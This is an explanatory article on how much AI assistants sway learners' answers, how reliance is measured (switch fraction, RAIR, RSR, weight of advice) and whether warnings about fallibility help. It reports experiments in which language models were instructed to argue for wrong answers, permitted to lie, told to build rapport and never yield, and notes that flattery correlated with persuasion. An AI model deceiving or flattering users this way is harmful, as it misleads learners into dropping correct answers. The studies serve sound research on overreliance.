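# How far AI assistants sway users' answers, and what disclosing their fallibility changes

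## What it means for an assistant to sway an answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. People often ask an assistant a question they have already answered, and then change their answer. Researchers in psychology and computing measure how often that happens, how often the change is for the worse, and whether telling people that the assistant can be wrong helps.

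*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) sets up a typical case. A psychology undergraduate answers thirty two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and marks their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0% to 100%. Later the student discusses one of the questions with an advisor in a chat window for up to five minutes, then answers it again. The advisor is a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first experiment), and the researchers have told it which answer to argue for. In one of the conversations printed in the paper, the participant started with the right answer. The model had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, but this time it argued for the wrong one, and the participant switched.

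### Answer, advice, second answer

In nearly all the research on this subject, a person gives an initial answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

The design predates chatbots and comes from psychological research on how people take advice from each other, in particular from the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge" is whoever has to make the decision, and the advisor offers an opinion but has no further say. Treffenstädt, in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), explains that earlier research on group decisions mostly studied groups of equals, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Someone who asks a doctor or a lawyer for advice fits neither case, because two people take part but only one of them decides.

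Hundreds of experiments have used some version of this. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles on advice and found that laboratory experiments dominate. Participants usually answer numerical questions, see what one or more anonymous peers answered, and then revise. In many of these experiments, nobody played the advisor. As Treffenstädt points out, participants often saw only computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. Since the advice already appeared only as a line on a screen, replacing the human advisor with an AI system was a small step. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, calls the two arrangements very similar.

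In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted the outcome and rated their confidence again.

To tell whether an assistant swayed a user's answer, researchers need to know the user's initial answer. Suppose a chatbot gives two students the answer B, and both hand in B. One had written B before opening the chat, and the other had written D. Only the second student changed their answer, but a researcher who collected only the final answers would count both as swayed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should,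 and 20 of them collected an initial answer before showing the advice. Studies that show the advice together with the question cannot measure how often people change their minds.

People sometimes change their answers for reasons other than the advice. Someone who was more or less guessing may guess differently the second time, so careful studies compare the rate of switching with the rate expected by chance alone.

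The three-step design also has drawbacks. Writing down an answer slightly commits people to it, so they may treat advice differently from people who simply ask. As Kämmer and colleagues note, participants in most laboratory studies also receive advice whether or not they want it. At home, users decide when to ask, and they probably ask most when they have little idea of the answer. In work on human advice, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) distinguished people who already have an opinion they can revise from people who may have hardly any basis for forming one, such as a student new to a topic. The three-step design requires an initial answer from both groups.

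### Influence, reliance, trust and error detection

Four ideas run together easily in this field, and a good deal of confusion follows when they do.

An assistant sways a user's answer when the answer moves towards the assistant's advice. Some studies also count shifts in confidence, since a person can keep the same answer but become much less sure of it.

Reliance means acting on the advice, whether or not the answer changes. A student who has chosen B, sees that the chatbot also gives B, and hands it in without the check they had planned has relied on the chatbot, even though their answer stayed the same. The final answer can also differ from the advice a student relied on. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT during quizzes, has a category called "failed application" for students who followed correct guidance and still arrived at a wrong solution.

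Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, for example, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had students rate their agreement with a statement that began "I would trust an LLM-based chatbot approved by my course instructor". Trust is only loosely related to reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis add that people may have to use a system they do not much trust, and can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

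Error detection means recognising that a particular piece of advice is wrong. It is the hardest of the four to observe because it happens in the user's head, so researchers have to give people a way to show it. Tiffany Wenting Li's team gave learners tools for double-checking a chatbot's answers and an incentive to report its errors, according to Stevens News, the news service of Stevens Institute of Technology.

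An invented example shows the difference between influence, reliance, trust and error detection. A student with a problem set due at midnight has rated a chatbot 2 out of 7 for trust in a survey. Her own answer to one question is C, which is correct. The chatbot gives A, and she writes A because she has no time to rework the problem. The chatbot influenced her answer and she relied on it, although she hardly trusts it and noticed no error. Her roommate also starts with C and gets the same advice, but finds a wrong sign in the chatbot's algebra and keeps C. A classmate keeps C too, because he never reads what chatbots write. The roommate and the classmate hand in the same answer, but only the roommate detected the error. The classmate would have ignored the chatbot even if it had been right and he had been wrong.

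This matters for judging any attempt to warn people. Users who report less trust after a warning may still follow the assistant as often as before. If they do follow it less often, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may have become more like the classmate.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the assistant when its advice is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the assistant when its advice is right and one's own answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behavior, so a user who feels uneasy about a chatbot but copies its wrong answer has still over-relied on it.

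Researchers disagree about whether it counts as over-reliance when a student gives a wrong answer, the chatbot gives the same one, and the student keeps it. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, it does, because the final answer matches wrong advice. A newer approach, from Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only cases where the person and the assistant disagreed at the start, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the student followed the chatbot or merely shared its mistake. The newer rule seems better for studying influence, but it leaves out cases where the assistant's agreement may have kept a student from rechecking a wrong answer.

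Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to interpret separately, because a user can avoid over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it. Researchers want users to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, which they call appropriate reliance. So when a warning leads people to accept less wrong advice, it also matters how much correct advice they rejected.

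### Why learners are a hard case

People usually need some knowledge of a subject to tell right advice from wrong, and learners have little. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know, which makes it hard for them to catch mistakes. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how students learn programming with AI, observes that fluent output can persuade most when the learner has the least independent knowledge to check it against.

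A student may well notice a reference to a textbook that does not exist, or an answer to the wrong question, but is less likely to notice a flawed step in a statistical argument. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) argues that detecting such subtle errors takes expertise in the subject, and that novices lack both this expertise and practice in judging their own understanding. Tone does not help them either, since most public chatbots give confident and eloquent answers by default. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, write that learners also miss errors because they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to keep in mind at once, and put finishing the task ahead of understanding it.

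Expertise doesn't always protect people from accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations invented by a language model. But a lawyer knows where to look up a case, while a beginner in statistics may not know how to check an explanation. The harm can also last longer for the beginner, who is trying to learn a method and may repeat the error next week.

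Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), however, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, point to research on worked examples with deliberate mistakes, which students can learn from by finding and correcting them. On this view, a tutor's errors are not harmful in themselves, and their effect depends on how the student engages with them. That may be right, but a student who believes the mistake is the correct method won't try to correct it.

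### Ways of telling users that an assistant can be wrong

Any message telling users that the assistant can be wrong is a fallibility disclosure. Five forms come up in research and in products:

- A disclaimer is a general warning, the same whatever the answer. The familiar example is "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Nagashima and colleagues wrote one for schoolchildren about a cartoon fox, which began "Maddox can make mistakes".
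- A stated error rate puts a number on the risk. A message of this kind might read: "This system is wrong in about one case in five."
- A hedged answer expresses doubt in its own wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) took the title of their study from one, *I'm Not Sure, But…*
- A disclosure of the assistant's instructions shows users what the developers told the model to do. Bo and colleagues showed some students the tutor's full instructions, including the line "your function is to assist students in understanding and solving assignment problems". Others saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions, for instance that it "will not provide code snippets or direct solutions".
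- A lesson on the assistant's limits takes longer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for middle-school pupils. A teacher in such a lesson might say: "It can sound just as sure when it is wrong, so check the steps yourself."

These serve different purposes. A disclaimer appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so users can't use it to decide which answer to doubt. At best it prompts them to check, which they may not be able to do. An error rate has the same limitation, although it shows roughly how much checking is worthwhile. A hedged answer marks a particular answer as doubtful, and is useful to the extent that the marked answers are the wrong ones. The assistant's instructions mostly describe its purpose, and a student could read them all without learning how often it makes mistakes. Of the five, only the lesson is meant to improve the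 user's ability to check, and *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* would go further and have students practise on output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason.

The placement of warnings also varies. The fox's warning appeared on an introductory page three times during the lessons. Bo and colleagues had their tutor end each reply with a reminder to check it. Jones and colleagues stated in their instructions that "The advisor may not always be correct." The participant who gave up the right answer had been told, before the first conversation, to think critically.

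## The measures of influence, worked through on one class

In a made-up example, students in a statistics class answer a total of 100 two-option questions, each before and after reading the assistant's advice. The numbers are simple enough to check by hand, and the example shows how much the common measures of influence can differ.

Before reading the advice, the students are right in 60 cases. The assistant is right in 80. The cases overlap like this:

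| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 50 | 10 |
| Student wrong | 30 | 10 |

Each question has only two options, so a student and an assistant who are both wrong picked the same answer. They therefore disagree in 40 cases, made up of 30 where only the assistant is right and 10 where only the student is right. After reading the advice, students switch in 24 of the 30 and 7 of the 10, and they keep all their other answers. They end up right in 77 cases: the 50 where both were right, the 24 where they switched to the right answer, and the 3 where they kept the right answer despite the advice.

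### Agreement and switching

The easiest thing to count is how often the final answers match the advice:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

The class scores (60 + 31) ÷ 100 = 91%, but 60 of those 91 answers already matched the chatbot's before the students saw its answers. A class that never opened the chatbot would still score 60%, so a score of 91% doesn't show near-total deference.

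The switch fraction leaves those 60 out:

switch fraction = switches to the assistant's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

Here it is 31 ÷ 40, or 77.5%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports both measures for people who answered logic questions with an AI system's help. The paper restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to disagreements too.

The switch fraction is the more useful of these two measures for studying influence, but it counts the 24 good switches and the 7 bad ones alike. It also works only for questions where students choose a single answer. When students may tick several options, researchers can count how many options the students change, as in an experiment in a university database course.

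### How much switching is chance

Some of those 31 students might have changed their answers without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimate how many with a short formula for two-option questions:

probability of switching by chance = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the person's confidence in the initial answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, while someone with no idea picks again at random and lands on the other option half the time. If the students' average confidence in the 40 disputed answers was 0.5, the probability of switching by chance would be (1 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Chance alone would then produce about 10 switches, leaving about 21 to attribute to the advice.

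The correction matters most when people are unsure. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question each participant discussed was one they had been especially unsure about, and the chance rate averaged 40%. A switch fraction of 45% there would have been very little evidence of influence.

The formula is only a rough guide. People who remember their first answer may repeat it even if it was a guess, which makes the real chance rate lower than the formula gives. People also interpret confidence sliders differently. If a student marks 50% to mean "a coin toss", the formula gives a chance rate of 25%, when it should be 50%. A control group that answers twice without advice would measure the chance rate more directly.

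### Movement short of a switch

In the class, a student moves all the way to the assistant's answer or not at all. When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A student who estimates 40, reads that the assistant says 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in the appendix to their review, which would give 1.33.)

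The measure can be extreme when the advice is close to the initial answer, because the denominator is then tiny. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a trial with 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) give the example of someone who moves from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which produces a weight of −69.3. They excluded weights below −5 or above 5.

An average can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 might come from a class in which everyone went halfway or from one in which half the students copied the number and half ignored it. To say how often people relied on the advice, researchers have to choose a cut-off, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Bo, Wan and Anderson counted reliance in 79.7% of trials when the weight had to exceed 0.01, in 60.7% when the cut-off was 0.5, and in 32.7% when it was 0.99.

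The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether it was wise to move toward the advice. That can be hard to judge with numerical estimates, because advice that is far too low can still improve an estimate that was even lower.

Confidence can also move when the answer doesn't. Jones and colleagues put each answer on a scale from −100, for complete confidence in the option the assistant argued against, to +100, for complete confidence in the option it argued for. Then:

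confidence change = (final position − initial position) ÷ 2

Halving the difference keeps the result between −100 and +100. Suppose a student is 80% confident in A, and after the assistant argues for B, the student stays with A but is only 20% confident. The student has moved from −80 to −20, which is 30 points after halving, but the switch fraction doesn't count this as a switch. Another student who goes from 10% confident in A to 10% confident in B moves only 10 points but counts as a full switch.

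Other studies use the same name for something different. Bo, Wan and Anderson asked people how sure they were of whatever answer they had just given, from 1 to 5, and subtracted the first rating from the second. A student who rated their confidence 4 when they chose A, and 4 again after switching to B, scores zero despite having changed their mind. That version suits the study's question of whether people become surer of themselves after good decisions than after bad ones, but it's a poor measure of influence. Both versions also depend on people reporting their confidence accurately.

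### Three different over-reliance rates

Unlike the measures so far, over-reliance depends on whether the advice was right. The class has at least three over-reliance rates, each with a different denominator.

The assistant gave wrong advice to 10 students who had the right answer, and 7 of them took it, so over-reliance is 70% if only disagreements count. If all wrong advice counts, there are 20 cases, because another 10 students had already made the same mistake unaided. The final answer matches the advice in 17 of the 20 (those 10 plus the 7 switches), so over-reliance is 85%. The appendix in Raees and Papangelis gives another version, which divides the 7 bad switches by all 40 disagreements to get 17.5%.

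The 17.5% figure is the easiest to misread. It would fall if the assistant became more accurate, even if students accepted wrong advice as readily as before, because they would receive less of it.

The choice affects under-reliance too. Students rejected correct advice in 6 cases, which is 20% of the 30 cases where it contradicted a wrong answer but only 7.5% of the 80 cases where the advice was correct. For the same student responses, counting all advice gives 85% over-reliance and 7.5% under-reliance, while counting only disagreements gives 70% and 20%.

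### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring appropriate reliance with two numbers:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the assistant was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ cases where only the student was right

For the class, RAIR is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 and RSR is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. The students took most of the good advice available to them but resisted little of the bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that both numbers would ideally be 1. Copying every AI answer gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and ignoring every AI answer gives the reverse.

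Both measures leave out the 60 cases of agreement, including the 10 shared mistakes. They can also depend on very few answers. If one more student had kept a correct answer against wrong advice, the class's RSR would have risen from 0.30 to 0.40. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the system gave wrong advice on two questions in each batch of six. A participant's RSR for one batch could therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone who had answered both of those questions wrong unaided.

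When a question has more than two options, a student and an assistant can disagree and both be wrong, and the definitions treat these cases differently. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses a definition from Schemmer's team that counts them towards neither ratio, since RSR covers only people who started with the right answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson, who used five-option questions, treat a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance and a refusal to switch as good self-reliance. They reason that the advice could not have helped, so the person would have done better to keep thinking. That seems fair, but it means their RSR measures something different from Schemmer's.

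A related measure puts all the disagreements together:

accuracy under initial disagreement = right final answers after disagreement ÷ cases of initial disagreement

The class scores (24 + 3) ÷ 40 = 67.5%. If everyone had copied the assistant, the score would have been 75%, so copying a good assistant can raise the score on this measure.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final answers, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Eight each reported under-reliance, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Five used accuracy under initial disagreement, and only one used the weight of advice. The reviewers left out studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so those measures are more common in the field than in this sample. It's a little worrying that more studies reported over-reliance than under-reliance, since a warning can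 reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance.

### A warning that doubles self-reliance and lowers accuracy

Suppose a class with the same initial answers gets the same advice, but the teacher now warns that the assistant can be wrong. These students are more cautious, switching in 15 of the 30 cases where only the assistant is right and in 4 of the 10 where only the student is right.

| Measure | Without the warning | With the warning |
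|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 91% | 79% |
| Switch fraction | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| Over-reliance, disagreements only | 70% | 40% |
| Over-reliance, all wrong advice | 85% | 70% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 71% |

The warning prevented three switches to wrong answers and nine to right ones, so the class got six more questions wrong. A paper could still truthfully report that the warning doubled self-reliance and cut over-reliance from 70% to 40%.

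The general rule follows from adding up where right answers come from. If students keep their answers whenever the assistant agrees with them, then:

final accuracy = share where both are right + (share where only the assistant is right × RAIR) + (share where only the student is right × RSR)

Without the warning, that is 0.50 + (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.77. A warning doesn't alter the three shares, because they depend only on the initial answers and the advice. It can alter only RAIR and RSR. So:

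change in accuracy = (share where only the student is right × change in RSR) + (share where only the assistant is right × change in RAIR)

For the class, this is (0.10 × 0.30) + (0.30 × −0.30) = 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.06. RSR rose as much as RAIR fell, but RAIR applies to three times as many cases.

With a worse assistant, the same warning would have helped. Say the students are still right in 60 cases, but the assistant is right in only 50. Both are right in 30, only the student in 30, only the assistant in 20, and neither in 20. If RAIR and RSR change just as before, accuracy rises from 55% to 58%. (The students would have done better still by ignoring the assistant, since they started at 60%.)

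When RSR rises by the same amount as RAIR falls, whether final accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the students or the assistant were more accurate to begin with. The share of cases where only the student is right, minus the share where only the assistant is right, equals the students' initial accuracy minus the assistant's, because the cases where both are right cancel out. In the original class, a shift of 0.30 in both measures therefore changes final accuracy by 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.06. A warning that makes people equally wary of good and bad advice will raise their accuracy only if they were already more accurate than the assistant, and learners often aren't.

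This makes it risky to apply laboratory results to the classroom. Experimenters need plenty of wrong advice to study how people respond to it. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave right and wrong advice equally often, and He and colleagues made their system right two times out of three. A warning that raises accuracy under those conditions might lower it with an assistant that is right 95% of the time. Schöffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, likewise argue for distinguishing how people rely on AI from how good their decisions are.

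Teachers care about more than accuracy. A student who drops a correct method for a wrong one may be worse off than a student who misses a chance to be corrected. If one bad switch does more than three times as much harm as one missed good switch, the warning in the example was worth having, but anyone making that case would have to justify the ratio.

RAIR and RSR can be combined in one score. Bo, Wan and Anderson divide RAIR by 1 − RSR to compare how readily people follow right advice with how readily they follow wrong advice. The class's ratio improves from 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14 to 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other researchers use measures based on the sum of RAIR and RSR, which stays at 1.10 for the class. The class's accuracy falls, however, and neither the ratio nor the sum includes how often the assistant is right.

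### How much people rely, and how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the usual definition of appropriate reliance is flawed because it depends on how a decision turned out. A student who knows nothing about a question makes a sensible choice by following an assistant that is right 80% of the time, but if the answer happens to be wrong, the student has over-relied under that definition.

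The definition can also give conflicting results for the same class. In the class without the warning, students scored 77% with the assistant's help, compared with 60% for students alone and 80% for the assistant alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But they accepted bad advice seven times and refused good advice six times, which suggests they followed it too much.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as a probability:

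reliance level = Pr(final answer = advice, given that advice ≠ initial answer)

The class's reliance level is 0.775, the same as its switch fraction. This measure adds a comparison with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the question, the initial answer and the advice, knows how reliable each source tends to be, and always picks the initial answer or the advice, whichever has the better expected score. People over-rely if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is lower.

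The first reference score, the baseline, is the best result from a blanket policy of either always keeping one's own answer or always following the assistant. In the class, that is 80%. The second, the benchmark, is the best result from choosing case by case. A judge who could spot every error would score 90%, because the student and the assistant are both wrong in the other 10 cases. The 10-point difference is the most that combining student and assistant could add. This judge would follow the assistant in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75%, so the class slightly over-relies on the assistant.

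The framework next splits the students' shortfall in two by calculating how the perfect judge would score if forced to switch exactly as often as the students did. With 31 switches, the judge would make all 30 good ones and one bad one, and score 89%. So the students lost 1 point by switching too often (90 − 89) and 12 points by switching in the wrong places (89 − 77). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 10 points available and call the results reliance loss (0.1) and discrimination loss (1.2).

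With the warning, the students switch 19 times. A perfect judge with 19 switches would score 79%. Reliance loss is now (90 − 79) ÷ 10 = 1.1, and discrimination loss is (79 − 71) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The unwarned students already relied on the assistant about as much as they should have, but they chose poorly when to rely on it. The warning mostly changed how much they relied on it.

Discrimination loss fell from 1.2 to 0.8 because warned students switched less often, not because they judged the advice better. Unwarned students followed 80% of the good advice they disagreed with and 70% of the bad, while warned students followed 50% and 40%, so the gap was 10 percentage points in both cases. Students who switched equally often but at random would have scored 75.5% without the warning and 69.5% with it, and the actual students beat those scores by 1.5 points each time. The loss was smaller with the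 warning because even a perfect judge can gain less from 19 switches than from 31.

The benchmark also depends on what a person could have known. A beginner who can't tell good advice from bad can do no better than always follow the assistant, so that student's benchmark is 80%, the same as the baseline. With real data, nobody knows exactly what participants could have worked out, so Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower limits for the benchmark.

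Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the system's answers did not improve results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the system too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. If they are right, people might have done much better with help seeing which answers were doubtful, while telling them to trust the system less would have made little difference.

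Another of the three, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), is relevant to the three-step design. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some committed to a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's straight away. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for an initial answer lets researchers measure how much people rely on advice, but it may therefore also change that reliance.

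A newer experiment shows why the separation is useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the experiment found no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

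### Where the measures stop working

Guo and colleagues' framework assumes a choice between two answers, the person's and the AI's. They acknowledge that it does not suit numerical questions, where people can settle on a value between the two. Most of the other measures also need clear advice and a known right answer, and chatbot conversations often have neither.

Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to make of a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or the other way round. A reply can also be partly right, and the chatbot's influence may build up over many messages, including in how the user frames the problem. Jones and colleagues avoid these problems by fixing two possible answers in advance and measuring only before and after the conversation. But a switch fraction can't be calculated for a student who asks for comments on an essay plan and takes up two of five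 suggestions. For work like that, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the student's draft with the final version, for instance by counting the edits between them. An edit count can show how much the student changed, but not whether the suggestions were good.

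## How often people adopt answers from an assistant that is always wrong

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues test whether people stop following an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers, and what information they need before they stop. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

Many of the thirty questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. The correct answer is day 9. Another question is which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards. The balloon moves forwards. Students in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin.

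Each student then discussed five of the questions with the assistant. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the student had answered confidently and correctly, and two the student had answered confidently but wrongly. These conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. In every group, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge it by how often it agreed with them.

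In the fifth conversation the assistant always argued against the student's answer. The main result of each experiment is the switch fraction for this conversation:

| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Advisor right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
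| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The advisor was always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued for the right answer with about half of the participants in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, and gave everyone wrong advice only in Experiment 3.

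### Experiment 1: the correct answer after every conversation

After each conversation, the 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 answered again and then learned the correct answer, which also showed them whether the assistant had been right. By the fifth conversation, students with the always-wrong assistant had seen it fail four times, and 61% still adopted its answer. The figure was 95% for the always-right assistant and 80% for the one that had been right twice. With about 40 students in each group, only the gap between 95% and 61% was statistically clear.

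Afterwards, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant in a real situation. The always-wrong assistant got 2.5 out of 7, even though most of the students who rated it had just followed it. They also could not tell why it had been wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes or been instructed to mislead them. The researchers had told it that it could lie, and that it should build rapport and never change its answer.

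The rates are high partly because the researchers chose a fifth question the student had been least sure about, to get the largest effect they could. The always-wrong assistant's rate of 61% is only 21 points above the 40% expected by chance. Feedback seemed to have more effect on the earlier questions, where students had been confident. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them on those questions, the share who gave in fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

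### Experiments 2 and 3: no feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never told them the correct answers. The track record then made no difference, with switch fractions of 90%, 88% and 89%.

The two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. Experiment 3 addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, so any student who switched was over-relying on it.

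Without feedback, 48% of the students who talked to the always-wrong assistant gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those whose assistant had been right until then. The two groups had 97 students between them, so the gap comes to about five people, which is well within what chance would produce and does not show that a bad record made the assistant more persuasive. Jones and colleagues again found no sign that students without feedback followed the always-wrong assistant less.

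Confidence protects people less than the fall from 89% to 48% suggests. The formula predicts that people who are 95% confident would switch by chance only about 3% of the time, so 48% is about 45 points above chance, compared with about 50 points for the 89% in Experiment 2. The comparison is rough, because unsure people have less room to rise above chance, but the assistant clearly had a large effect on confident people too.

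Feedback cut the switch fraction for the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21%, a level not reliably above chance. It also raised the switch fraction for the always-right assistant from 38% to 67%. Students who had seen the assistant be right four times were more likely to adopt its first wrong answer. This may be the more important result for everyday use, because most assistants are right far more often than wrong. Feedback taught students how reliable the assistant had been, but a good record did not help them recognize the one wrong answer.

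Students without feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time. In the final survey, they also judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Students with no idea of the answer might also follow an advisor they doubt, which could explain Experiment 2 but not Experiment 3, where students had been 95% confident and correct.

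Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The first conversations of Experiment 4 support the claim that it starts high. When GPT-5 disagreed with people it had never advised before, 83% adopted its answer. After a perfect record, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. But most of the advice was correct in the first case, and only half was in the second. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. A good record therefore probably adds some trust to a high starting level.

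### When true answers were more persuasive

In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage, their term for wrong answers being harder to argue for than right ones. The assistant persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that was not significant. Students answered 51% of these questions correctly before the conversation and 47% after it.

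The assistant was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong among people who had been confident. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the assistant had any record, it persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. The researchers also pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's honesty on the current question did not depend on its record. They estimated that the assistant's advantage from being right was about 1 percentage point with people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points with people who had been 90% confident.

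Nearly all of this came from people who were confidently right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that the assistant would talk them out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. Confidence made much less difference to people who were wrong. This may be because people who are confidently right often know the reason for their answer and can use it to test what the assistant tells them. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so they were confidently right about one answer in nine. The questions were meant to be misleading, and the share would be higher on easier material, but people don't usually ask an assistant about things they are sure of.

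Part of the advantage may come from the model rather than the people. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend, almost always when that answer was wrong. When told to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it abandoned that answer 54% of the time. When the researchers removed such conversations from the pooled data, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became stronger. Jones and colleagues also point out that a model may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway. If so, the advantage would disappear on any question the model gets wrong, which is where users would need it most.

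Students who said they disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct initial answers but were no better at resisting the assistant. Of the assistant's tactics, flattery, including in its first message, was most strongly correlated with successful persuasion, but this doesn't show that flattery caused it. GPT-5 used flattery much less often than GPT-4.5 had.

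### One-line hints and human advisors

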